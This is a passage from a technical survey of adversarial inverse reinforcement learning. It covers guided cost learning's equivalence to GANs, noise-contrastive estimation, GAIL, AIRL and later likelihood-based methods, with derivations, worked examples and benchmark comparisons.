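L_G = E_q[c_θ + log Z + log q] = E_q[c_θ] − H(q) + log Z.

The generator cannot change log Z, so it minimizes expected cost minus entropy, which is the objective guided cost learning already uses for its controller. Using only one of the two original losses would give a different objective.

In an image GAN, the generator learns by backpropagation through the discriminator. A robot's policy can't learn this way without a model of the robot's physics to backpropagate through, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with the log-odds as its reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) still introduces adversarial reward learning with this derivation.

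### What the equivalence requires

The proof uses the current model as the demonstrators' density, whereas the original algorithm uses a Gaussian. It therefore shows that GANs are equivalent to a variant of guided cost learning, not to the version that ran on the robot.

Using the model makes the gradient more stable because the factor that multiplies each trajectory's gradient, p_θ/(½p_θ + ½q), equals 2D and so cannot exceed 2. For the poor controller that reaches the slot in 1% of runs, a run that reaches the slot counts 66 times as much as an average draw under ordinary importance sampling, but just under twice as much here. *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012) makes the same observation about a closely related classifier, whose gradient is very stable because the corresponding factor is always below one.

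Using the current model in place of the demonstrators' density biases the estimate of Z. The mixture's true density is ½p_demo + ½q, so the estimate is right in general only if the model already matches the demonstrators. In the four-trajectory example with θ = 1 and a uniform controller, the discriminator's best Z is 1.74 instead of 1.51. Finn and colleagues say that knowing the generator's density gives an unbiased estimate of Z without any assumptions about the generator. That is true if the demonstrators' density is also known, but not when the current model replaces it.

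The gradient is affected too. The table gives its value at θ = 1 for the five demonstrations used earlier, with unlimited samples from the controller. The exact value is −0.245.

| How the second term of the gradient is computed | Uniform controller | Controller that matches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average over runs, with importance weights | −0.245 | −0.245 |
| Structured discriminator, with Z at its optimum | −0.143 | −0.123 |
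| Average over runs, without weights | −1.8 | −0.245 |

The discriminator's gradient has the right sign in both columns but is too small. It is exactly half the true gradient when the controller matches the model. *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (Goodfellow, 2014) had already proved this for a classifier whose artificial samples come from a new copy of the model at every step. Doubling the step size removes the factor of one half.

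The proof also depends on treating the weights as constants when differentiating L. The substitute density contains the cost, so automatic differentiation of all of L would multiply each trajectory's contribution by an extra factor of 1 − D. The gradient would then generally not be zero even if the model, the controller and the demonstrators all had the same distribution over trajectories. Minimising the discriminator's loss avoids this mistake, because its ordinary gradient is already correct.

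The cost gradients agree only while Z is at its optimum. In practice, training updates Z and θ together in small steps, so Z lags behind its optimum and the gradients agree only approximately. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, as the original paper does.

Guided cost learning uses maximum likelihood to train the cost, which is part of the discriminator. The controller, which is the generator, minimises KL(q‖p) and is not a maximum-likelihood model of the demonstrations. Despite appearances, the equivalence therefore does not contradict Goodfellow's proof that no choice of discriminator makes a GAN's generator follow the maximum-likelihood gradient.

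He also pointed out that the convergence proof for GANs holds for arbitrary functions but not for neural networks, whose alternating updates might oscillate without converging. The equivalence therefore gives no new guarantee that guided cost learning converges. Finn and colleagues did not test the adversarial version. Fu and colleagues, who named it GAN-GCL, were the first to test it and got poor results.

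### Noise-contrastive estimation

Learning Z as a parameter of a classifier is older than GANs. In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) train a classifier to distinguish data from artificial noise with a known density. When there are equal amounts of data and noise, their classifier has the same form as the structured discriminator, with the noise density in place of q.

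Maximum likelihood cannot learn Z as a free parameter, because its loss is E_demo[c_θ] + log Z, and training could lower this forever by shrinking Z. In the classifier, a smaller Z makes noise look more like data, which increases the loss on noise samples. Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the best solution is the true, normalised density, even though the method does not require the model to integrate to one. The result requires the noise to have positive density wherever the data do.

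According to *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022), noise-contrastive estimation outperforms maximum likelihood with the partition function estimated by importance sampling. This favors the classification loss over guided cost learning's original loss, but the result is for noise that stays fixed throughout training.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen advise choosing fixed noise that is similar to the data, because very different noise, such as random flailing in the plate task, is too easy to recognise. Goodfellow and colleagues add that learning slows dramatically once the model is roughly right about a few of the variables, because the noise doesn't become harder to recognise as the model improves.

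GAN-GCL retrains the controller, which serves as its noise distribution, to follow the model. Conversely, *f-GAN* (2016) treats noise-contrastive estimation as a GAN with a fixed generator.

Retraining can also change the answer when no cost fits the demonstrations perfectly. In the four-trajectory example, the demonstrators never end at 2 or 5 cm, and no θ reproduces this behavior. Noise-contrastive estimation with uniform noise gives θ = 1.86, while maximum likelihood gives 1.73. If the controller matches the model throughout training, the discriminator's gradient is half the likelihood gradient, so training the discriminator also gives 1.73.

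### An energy-based model without weights

A few months before the equivalence paper, Kim and Bengio (2016) combined an energy function with a trained generator in *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation*. They wanted to avoid Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples by many small random moves and rarely crosses from one cluster of likely images to another. One network computes each image's energy, and a second generates the images used to estimate the gradient of log Z.

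They could not compute their generator's density, so they used its images without weights. Their gradient is the average over data minus the unweighted average over generated images. The last row of the table shows that this gradient is exact when the generator matches the model but can be more than seven times too large when the generator does not. In the same two cases, the structured discriminator's gradient is wrong by at most about half.

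Without a density, they could not compute the generator's entropy either. They needed an entropy term to stop the generator from producing only a few low-energy images, so they approximated it with a regulariser based on batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Neither problem arises with a robot's policy, because the probability of each action is known.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

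Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone should learn a cost if the goal is a policy. They proved that if we run maximum causal entropy IRL with any cost function allowed, and then train a policy on the learned cost, the resulting policy is, apart from a preference for randomness, the one whose visits to state-action pairs best match the expert's. The penalty IRL places on the cost function determines how to measure the mismatch.

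Without a penalty, the policy matches the expert's visits exactly, and the costs are the multipliers that enforce the match, like the feature weights in the original maximum-entropy derivation. This is impractical with few demonstrations, because the policy would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that makes the mismatch equal, up to a constant, to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a GAN minimises.

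Their method, GAIL, alternates between two steps. First, it runs the policy and trains a discriminator to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's. Then it improves the policy by a limited step of reinforcement learning, where the cost of a pair is the logarithm of the discriminator's estimated probability that the pair came from the policy. The discriminator is an ordinary neural network that does not include the policy's density.

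Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. It almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a humanoid task, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tested, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60%. On a reaching task, behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations. Most of these results support Finn and colleagues' argument in the equivalence paper that adversarial training can be better than fitting a policy directly to the demonstrations, even when the policy's density is known.

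GAIL needs few demonstrations but many interactions with the environment, about as many as reinforcement learning needed to train the expert on the true cost. Ho and Ermon note that guided cost learning needs fewer interactions because it fits linear models of the dynamics, but works only where such models are accurate. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) calls GAIL the best-known work of its kind and perhaps one of the most influential.

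Ho and Ermon left the entropy term out of GAIL on eight of the nine tasks. Cost learning in the maximum-entropy model fails without this term. GAIL can omit it because matching the expert already minimises the divergence, and GAIL doesn't need to produce a cost function that is usable after training.

When the policy matches the expert, the best unstructured discriminator outputs ½ for every state and action, so the cost derived from it is the same everywhere and cannot be used to train a new policy. The structured discriminator also outputs ½ everywhere, but its log-odds are −c_θ − log Z − log q, which must then be zero, so the cost c_θ must equal −log q − log Z. For example, if the controller has learned to end at the slot more often than 5 cm away, the cost must be lower at the slot, and that difference remains after training ends.

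## From whole trajectories to single state-action pairs

The adversarial form of guided cost learning, GAN-GCL, trains a discriminator on whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues got very poor results from it and designed AIRL, whose discriminator judges one step at a time. Yu and colleagues also attribute the change to the high variance of training on whole trajectories.

### Long sums and few labels

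The log-odds of GAN-GCL's discriminator contain −log q(τ), which in the plate task is a sum over 700 torques. The log-density of a sample from a d-dimensional Gaussian has variance d/2, so log q(τ) varies between runs of the same controller with a standard deviation of √350, or about 19. The learned cost has to cancel this variation almost exactly, because log-odds of 5 correspond to a probability above 99%. For the seven torques of a single step, the standard deviation is only 1.9.

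Small errors in the cost add up in the same way. An error of 0.1 at every step comes to 10 over 100 steps, which can move the discriminator's output from 0.5 to 0.99995. For a single step, the same error moves it only to 0.525.

Each trajectory also supplies only one label. The 20 plate demonstrations give a trajectory-level discriminator 20 positive examples, each with up to 3,900 numbers (32 state variables and seven torques at 100 steps). Splitting them into steps gives 2,000 positive examples with 39 numbers each. Neighbouring steps are similar, so these carry less information than 2,000 independent examples would, but they are still much harder to memorise. Once a network has memorised its trajectories, it classifies them with near certainty and its gradient almost vanishes. Fu and colleagues found that their trajectory-level discriminator overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor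 learning signal.

### The single-step discriminator

Let f(s, a) be a learned score for a step, where higher is better, so that f takes the place of minus the cost. As Kang shows, the log-odds of a whole trajectory are, up to a constant, the sum of f(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t) over its steps. GAN-GCL converts this sum into one probability. AIRL converts each term into a probability of its own:

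D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)).

The formula has no separate Z because f can absorb a constant. The policy's reward is again the log-odds. Taking logarithms gives

log D = f(s, a) − log(exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)),

log(1 − D) = log π(a | s) − log(exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)),

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

Suppose f is −1 for some action. If the policy takes that action 20% of the time, the reward is −1 + 1.61 = 0.61. If it takes the action 60% of the time, the reward is −1 + 0.51 = −0.49, so the reward for an action falls as the policy takes it more often. Summing the reward over a run and averaging over runs gives the expected total of f plus the policy's entropy, which is the sampler's objective from guided cost learning.

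Kang points out that AIRL's discriminator is a local substitute for the trajectory-level one and does not follow from it exactly. A true classifier of single steps would have to take into account how often the expert and the policy reach each state. Write d_E(s) and d_π(s) for these frequencies and π_E for the expert's policy. The ideal odds for a step are then d_E(s)π_E(a | s) / (d_π(s)π(a | s)). Setting them equal to exp f(s, a) / π(a | s) gives the best f:

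f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log(d_E(s) / d_π(s)).

If the expert spends 20% of the time near the slot and the policy only 2%, AIRL's best f includes an extra log 10, or about 2.3, for every action there. This draws the policy towards the slot, but the extra term shrinks as the policy improves. The best f therefore changes with the policy, whereas the best cost in GAN-GCL is the same for every policy.

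### An advantage instead of a cost

When the policy matches the expert, the extra term is zero and f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s). In the maximum-entropy model, this is the action's advantage, which is its value minus the value of the state. The state's value is the average action value under the policy plus the policy's entropy. The advantage shows how much better one action is than another in the same state, but it doesn't separate the immediate cost from what follows.

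The earlier example with two corrections shows the difference. The controller starts at a distance s from the slot, then corrects 44% of the distance with its first action and 80% of the remainder with its second. The true cost of the first action is ½a², which is lowest for no movement, but the advantage is highest for moving 44% of the distance towards the slot.

Now suppose that someone wires the motor backwards, and we train a new controller on each function. The controller trained on the true cost learns to push the other way, but the one trained on the advantage copies the expert's old commands and ends, on average, 2.6 times as far from the slot as it started. This happens because exp f is already a probability distribution over actions, so every state has a value of log 1 = 0 and no outcome is better than another, whatever the physics. Fu and colleagues therefore call the advantage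 a heavily entangled reward.

The link to maximum likelihood is also weaker than in GAN-GCL. Gleave and Toyer prove that the discriminator's gradient is half the maximum-entropy gradient if the dynamics are deterministic, there is no discounting, f is already the advantage for some reward, and the policy is optimal for that reward. Under these conditions exp f equals π, so D is ½ everywhere.

When f is not an advantage, the discriminator's gradient can differ from the likelihood gradient. For example, adding 1 to f at every step in runs of fixed length changes neither the best policy nor the likelihood of any trajectory, so the likelihood gradient with respect to this constant is zero. But D rises from 0.5 to 0.73 everywhere, and the discriminator's gradient pushes f back down. Gleave and Toyer note that nothing guarantees that f is ever an advantage during training. They regard the theorem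 as an intuition for why AIRL often works well, not as a proof of convergence, and add that people routinely use AIRL with discounting, where the two gradients do not match.

### A state-only reward

To recover a reward that survives a change in the physics, Fu and colleagues split the score into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The reward g depends only on the state. The other two terms are a shaping term, a kind of bonus that never changes which policy is best, and they can absorb the value of what follows. If the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and training reaches the global optimum, then g equals the true reward up to a constant, provided that the dynamics also meet a condition called decomposability.

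Decomposability requires that any two states be connected by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can be reached in one step from a common state. A grid where every move leads to an adjacent square fails this condition. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes colour, so no chain connects a black square to a white one. Adding an action that stays in place fixes this. Fu and colleagues say that all the environments in their experiments meet the condition, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard simulated robots do. Kang shows that all the conditions are necessary for the result. For instance, if g may also depend on the action, infinitely many splits fit the same f.

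### Benchmark scores

Fu and colleagues compared AIRL, GAN-GCL and GAIL on four simulated control tasks. Each method used 50 demonstrations from an expert trained on the true reward. All three trained their policies with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Task | Expert | AIRL, score depends on state and action | AIRL, state-only reward | GAIL | GAN-GCL |
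|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1537.9 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1358.7 | 460.6 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1811.2 | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1642.8 | −670.7 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 140.2 | −10.6 |
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −226.0 | −261.5 |

GAN-GCL did reasonably well only on Pendulum, the simplest task. On Swimmer it was no better than a random policy, which scored −11.5, and on Ant its score was about a third of the way from a random policy's to the expert's. AIRL and GAIL were close to the expert on every task, and Fu and colleagues consider the difference between the two methods negligible. Their table includes no measure of spread, so the 120-point difference between AIRL and GAIL on Ant could be due to chance.

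The version of AIRL that matched GAIL learns an advantage. Making the reward depend only on the state halved the score on Half-Cheetah, so making a reward portable can lower performance even in the environment where the demonstrations come from.

In tasks that end when the robot falls, a good score can also come from a constant added to f. The constant makes no difference when all runs have the same length, but when runs can end early, a positive constant rewards staying upright. Gleave and Toyer mention that a simulated one-legged hopper can seem competent after training on only a fixed positive reward for each step until it falls. They recommend comparing algorithms on tasks of fixed length.

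### Transfer to a changed environment

A second set of experiments tested the rewards after a change in the physics. Fu and colleagues first used a small artificial problem with 16 states and four actions. With a reward that depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy optimised for it remained optimal under new transition probabilities. A reward that also depended on the action led to a policy only slightly better than random.

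In a maze experiment, a wall moved between training and testing and blocked the route used in the demonstrations. New policies consistently reached the goal only when they were trained on a state-only reward learned by AIRL. Rewards that also depended on the action led them along the old route.

The best-known test used the Ant, a four-legged robot. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a healthy ant, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the frozen reward. With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3, about 41% of the 315.5 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. Policies trained on GAN-GCL's rewards scored −43.4 (state-only) and −44.8. AIRL's result is a real success on a hard problem, but it hardly fits the paper's description of such behaviour as "optimal or near-optimal".

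The GAIL-trained ant scored −58.8. The comparison gives AIRL an advantage, because the GAIL policy had to use its old gait on a damaged body without further training, while AIRL used its reward to train a new policy on that body. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, still presents the contrast as a dramatic demonstration of AIRL's portable reward.

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their Arctic shipping study, where they froze GAIL's training signal too and trained new policies on it. These policies reached their destination in 62% of test voyages, compared with 81% for AIRL's state-only reward and 9% for random moves. GAIL's signal evidently still contained information, although in theory it is useless once GAIL's policy matches the expert. However, Fu and colleagues designed the state-only reward for changes in physics, which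 the study did not test.

### What the comparison means for guided cost learning

These experiments are good evidence that a discriminator learns much better from single steps than from whole trajectories, at least with TRPO and 50 demonstrations. Fu and colleagues did not separate the possible causes. More demonstrations might have fixed the overfitting, for instance, but would not have shortened the sums.

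In their introduction, Fu and colleagues cite the 2016 robot paper as a method that AIRL beats by a wide margin, but the algorithm in their tables is GAN-GCL. Their results therefore do not show that the original guided cost learning fails. The 2016 algorithm, which used linear-Gaussian controllers, fitted dynamics, a pool of past runs and penalties on the cost, learned the plate task in 90 runs of a real arm. Fu and colleagues also name it as the only other IRL method they know of that scales to high-dimensional tasks with unknown dynamics.

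Gleave and Toyer point out that AIRL needs fewer special tricks than the 2016 algorithm and no importance sampling. Its discriminator never multiplies hundreds of densities, so it avoids the extreme weights that a long trajectory can produce.

### How reliable AIRL has proved

Later researchers often got worse results from AIRL than Fu and colleagues did. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, blame the alternating, adversarial form of training, which they describe as unstable and very sensitive to its settings. They gave each method a single demonstration per task and averaged over five runs:

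| Task | AIRL | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 991.4 | 996.9 | 5926.2 |
| Hopper | 13.5 | 3535.7 | 3632.8 |
| Walker | 72.8 | 4158.1 | 5524.5 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2251.4 | 1298.8 | 12266.1 |

Learning from one demonstration is much harder than learning from 50, and Chen and colleagues were promoting a competing method. But GAIL almost matched the expert on Hopper with the same single demonstration, so a lack of data cannot fully explain AIRL's failure there. AIRL and GAIL do not always perform about equally, as they did in the 2017 benchmarks.

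Assessments from 2026 are also mixed. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) credits AIRL with learning more efficiently from single steps, but describes the adversarial framework as prone to instability. Kang lists three ways it can fail: the alternating updates may not converge, the policy may collapse onto a few behaviours, or training may settle at a poor equilibrium.

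*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) fitted several models to the behaviour of 52 people. AIRL without a shaping term had an average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 14.5 to 16.7, depending on the random seed, while one of the paper's own variants scored 1.36 to 1.41. Yet AIRL's rewards correlated at almost 0.8 with those from the paper's method, so one model can predict behaviour much worse than another and still learn a similar reward.

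Implementation details matter too. In the shipping study, the 81% came from the original form of AIRL, which has π in the discriminator and a shaping term. A simplified version that used the classifier's log-odds directly as the reward reached 59%. The published code of a related method, which adds a hidden variable for each ship, averaged 35% across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

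Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review several reports of poor transfer and argue that the cause is the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train the policy, not AIRL itself. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only the current policy's runs, because it is more stable, and then training the new policy with one that reuses old runs, because it is more efficient. They base their defence of AIRL on a proof that rewards are almost always recoverable when there are very many states and the transition probabilities are random. A robot arm's transitions are far from random, because the arm can reach only nearby states in a twentieth of a second.

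## Later methods that keep, drop or avoid the weights

AIRL avoids importance weights by classifying single steps. Among methods that still maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, some average the policy's latest runs without weights, and others set up the problem so that the partition function Z never appears. The clearest recent use of importance weights is in language models, where a program can compute the probability of a whole trajectory exactly.

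### Weighted samples of text

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses guided cost learning's weighted estimate to train small language models to reason. It learns a process reward model, which scores every step of a written solution instead of only its final answer. It learns these scores from finished solutions written by a stronger model, whereas other methods get them from people who label each step or from many trial completions of each partial solution.

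A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The state is the problem plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. A trajectory is therefore a complete written solution. The model computes a probability for every possible next token as it writes, and the density of the solution is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it chose. With r_φ for the learned reward, the logarithm of the importance weight is

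log w = Σ_t r_φ(s_t, a_t) − Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t).

In the plate task, the controller's action probabilities were also known, but the physics was unknown and only roughly deterministic. Adding a token to a text is exactly deterministic, so there are no transition probabilities to cancel and lucky outcomes cannot distort the reward. The average weight is exactly Z, and no model has to be fitted.

The weights are just as unequal when the density is known. After training, the larger of the study's two models had an entropy of about 0.11 per token, so a typical solution of 1,000 tokens has a log-probability of about −110, and one of 900 tokens about −99. Unless the learned reward offsets the difference, the longer solution gets e¹¹, or about 60,000, times the weight of the shorter one.

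The estimate of Z can also be far too low. If every token has a reward of zero and the model chooses each one from 100,000 tokens, Z is the number of possible texts, which is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ for texts of 1,000 tokens. A typical sampled solution has a weight of only e¹¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, because nearly all of Z comes from gibberish that the policy never writes. Missing this gibberish may do little harm as long as the policy starts out fluent and changes only a little, but it leaves the reward of unusual text unconstrained.

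Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* by using a different target. They train a model to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Their target is the original model's distribution with the incorrect proofs removed, so they do not have to infer a reward. Z is then the probability that the original model's attempt is correct, and gibberish contributes nothing to it. Importance sampling can estimate this Z too. The ratio of the target's probability to the policy's can still be very large, so they cap a power of this ratio to limit the variance.

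In Wu and colleagues' version of guided cost learning, the policy writes four solutions to each problem, and four solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet serve as demonstrations. A program checks the final answers. The policy's correct solutions join the demonstrations, and only its incorrect ones enter the second term of the gradient, where they are weighted. The loss uses the average reward per token instead of the sum, to make it harder for the policy to exploit flaws in the reward. The update is therefore no longer the exact gradient of the likelihood.

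The policy's objective also differs. It mainly rewards getting the right answer, with the process reward multiplied by only 0.05 or 0.1. Guided cost learning trains its controller towards the model, which makes the weights more equal over time. Here the policy is not trained to match the model, so the weights have to correct a lasting mismatch.

The gains were modest. On five mathematics benchmarks, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 33.5%, compared with 31.7% for the same reinforcement learning with correct answers as the only reward, and 20.6% for behaviour cloning. (The first difference is 2.8 points in the paper's text but 1.8 in its table.) Most of the 1.8-point lead comes from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, of which the model solved three and the one rewarded only for correct answers solved one. The lead shrank to 0.7 points when Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers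 per problem instead of always taking the most probable token. It was larger on coding problems, at 27.7% against 24.1%.

When the policy's correct solutions no longer counted as demonstrations, the mathematics average fell to 31.7%, the same as without any process reward. So the method's advantage in mathematics depends on an answer checker to identify correct solutions, and most IRL problems lack one.

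The learned reward passed a re-optimisation test. Wu and colleagues froze it and used it to train a new copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on a different set of mathematics problems, without rewarding correct answers. The new model did about as well as one trained on correct answers. However, it started from the same pretrained model as the first policy, which makes this an easier test than a new robot or new physics.

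### Unweighted samples from a policy that keeps up

Maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL), introduced by Zeng and colleagues in 2022, uses the causal model, in which the gradient contains an unweighted average over runs of the best policy for the current reward. Finding that policy exactly would bring back the nested loop, so ML-IRL improves the policy by only one step. It then draws one run from the updated policy and one demonstration, and uses the difference between them to change the reward by one small step.

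This works if the policy learns faster than the reward changes. The policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the soft Q-function: the expected total of discounted reward and entropy after taking action a in state s. Let e_k be the largest error in Q after round k. One policy step multiplies the old error by at most the discount factor γ, and the change in the reward adds at most some amount δ:

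e_k ≤ γ · e_{k−1} + δ.

The error therefore settles at or below δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.1. If the reward steps are ten times smaller, the bound is 0.01, so small reward steps keep the policy close to optimal without an inner loop.

Zeng and colleagues prove that if the step size for reward updates is proportional to 1/√K over K rounds, the average squared gradient and the average error in the policy's log-probabilities both shrink in proportion to 1/√K. The algorithm finds the global optimum when the reward is linear, but may find only a local one when the reward is a neural network. The analysed algorithm evaluates each policy exactly, but in practice they replace this with a few updates of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards entropy.

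Finn and colleagues got a poor fit when they removed the weights from guided cost learning, which seems to contradict this result. The two results probably differ because the weights can be removed in two ways. An importance weight is exp(−c) divided by the sampling density. One can drop the whole weight or, as the older path-integral methods did, only the division. If the samples already come from a policy that fits the cost, keeping the factor exp(−c) counts the cost twice, and the weighted samples follow exp(−2c). In the four-trajectory example, cost learning then stops at θ = 0.87, half the right value. A controller that matches this flat cost ends 0.52 cm from the slot on average, compared with 0.2 cm for the demonstrators.

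ML-IRL leaves out both exp(−c) and the density. With deterministic dynamics, their ratio is the same for every trajectory once the policy matches the cost, so the unweighted average leads to the correct θ of 1.73.

The plain average would still be wrong for guided cost learning's pool of old runs, or after many cost updates without new runs. Suppose the policy fits θ = 1 but the cost has moved to θ = 1.2. The plain mean distance is 0.445 cm instead of the correct 0.355 cm, so the gradient is −0.245 instead of −0.155. More samples from the same policy do not reduce this error. ML-IRL keeps it small by drawing a new run for every reward update, which takes far more time and effort on a real arm than in a simulator.

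Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on five simulated robots with a single demonstration each. With a reward that depended on state and action, it reached 80% to 98% of the expert's score. On the four-legged Ant, it scored 4,984, compared with 1,154 for GAIL and 5,926 for the expert. They left AIRL out of these results because it performed poorly even after considerable tuning. They then froze a state-only reward and used it to train a new policy for an Ant with disabled legs. The new policy scored 188, compared with 320 for a policy trained on the true reward and 130 for AIRL.

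Later theory extended the two-speed argument to neural approximations of Q. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) gives two algorithms. The first has an inner loop that gets longer with each reward update, so 1,000 reward updates need about 500,000 updates of Q. The second updates Q only once per reward update, again with the policy changing faster than the reward.

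### An unweighted bound on guided cost learning's loss

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) starts from guided cost learning's weighted loss but drops the weights. The method is meant to learn a cost while the expert is still acting, so that a target, for example, can infer a radar's objective while the radar tracks it. The logarithm of a sum over samples makes this difficult because it does not split into one term per sample.

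They remove it with a bound. If all the weights lie between a and b, then

mean of log w_j ≤ log(mean of w_j) ≤ mean of log w_j + log((a + b)² / (4ab)).

The left-hand inequality is Jensen's, and the right-hand one is a reversed version of it. Ghanem and colleagues minimise the upper bound. Since log w_j is −c_θ(τ_j) − log q(τ_j), and only the cost depends on θ, the loss becomes the mean cost of the demonstrations minus the mean cost of the samples. Its gradient is an unweighted difference, as in ML-IRL.

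The bound guarantees little. If b is e¹⁰⁰ times a, the extra term is about 99. With a fixed sampler, the new loss can also keep falling forever, as in the four-trajectory example without weights. The method therefore relies on improving the sampler after every cost update.

Each update is a Newton step computed from one observation of the expert and one sample. It uses second derivatives as well as the gradient, so its size adapts to the shape of the loss. The matrix of second derivatives has an entry for every pair of parameters, which restricts the method to small networks. Ghanem and colleagues used two layers of 16 units for the control tasks.

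Their sampler plans every action by simulating many noisy trajectories. For the Half-Cheetah, it simulated 500 trajectories of 50 steps for each of the 200 steps in an episode, or 5 million simulated steps in all. A computer can easily do this, but the sampler requires a simulator, which guided cost learning did not.

All the methods compared used the same sampler. The table gives each method's average reward over all training episodes, where 1 is the expert's level, and the spread over 12 runs. This average favours methods that learn quickly.

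| Task | Guided cost learning (weighted) | ML-IRL (unweighted) | Recursive method (unweighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.92 ± 0.09 | 0.94 ± 0.09 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| MountainCar | 0.25 ± 0.19 | 0.25 ± 0.19 | 0.68 ± 0.32 |
| Half-Cheetah | −0.23 ± 1.27 | −0.32 ± 1.12 | 0.50 ± 0.59 |
| Hopper | 0.69 ± 0.08 | 0.65 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.11 |

Guided cost learning and ML-IRL differ by less than the spread on every task, so the weights made no visible difference. The sampler plans for the current cost at every step, so its runs probably fit that cost well, which is when the weights matter least. The recursive method has essentially the same loss as ML-IRL, so its lead must come from the Newton steps and the more frequent updates rather than its treatment of Z.

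### Comparing the demonstration with one planned trajectory

Mehrdad and colleagues adjust each sample's influence on Z separately, but not by its density. Their cost is a weighted sum of features, with θ as the feature weights. Leaving out some refinements, each iteration looks for the change Δθ that minimises

log(1 + Σ_i γ_i · exp(−Δθ · (f_i − f*))), with γ_i = exp(−θ · (f_i − f*)).

Here f_i are the features of sample i and f* those of the demonstration. γ_i is the probability of the sample relative to the demonstration under the current cost. In the four-trajectory example, with θ = 1 and a demonstration that ends at the slot, γ_i is 0.37 for a sample at 1 cm and 0.007 for one at 5 cm, so bad samples hardly affect the next step.

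Mehrdad and colleagues compare γ_i with guided cost learning's importance weights, but γ_i does not correct for how often the solver produces each trajectory. In their experiments, the sum contains only the latest trajectory, so the loss is that of a classifier distinguishing the demonstration from the solver's current best attempt.

The method needs very few samples. In one test, a simulated seven-joint arm had to reach a target among four boxes, and the cost had 37 features. The method needed 14 trajectories, compared with 20 and 55 for two path-integral methods. Under the true cost function, the cost of its final motion was 14% higher than the demonstration's, compared with 18% higher for the better of the two older methods. An early version of the learned cost sent the arm straight through the boxes, and this failure provided information that small variations of the demonstration did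 not. The demonstration came from the same solver, so it was close to optimal, unlike one a person would give.

### The same training for images

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) trains an energy function together with a diffusion model. A diffusion model makes an image by refining random noise step by step. Each refinement is an action, and the energy of the finished image serves as the cost. Ordinary training teaches the model to copy a fixed sequence of 1,000 or more refinements, which Yoon and colleagues liken to behaviour cloning. The images get worse when the model uses fewer steps.

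Let p be the distribution of real images, q the energy model and π the diffusion model. Training adjusts the energy to minimise, and the diffusion model to maximise,

KL(p‖q) − KL(π‖q).

The log Z terms cancel because each divergence contains one. At a temperature of 1, this leaves the mean energy of real images, minus the mean energy of generated images, plus the entropy of the generated images, up to a constant. The energy update is therefore an unweighted difference, and the diffusion model is trained towards low energy and high entropy, like the controller in guided cost learning.

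Importance weights would have been hard to use here because they require the density of the finished image. Many sequences of noise can lead to the same image, so the density is an integral over all of them, which can't be evaluated efficiently. For the same reason, Yoon and colleagues replace the entropy of the image with the entropy of the individual steps, which has a simple formula because each step is Gaussian.

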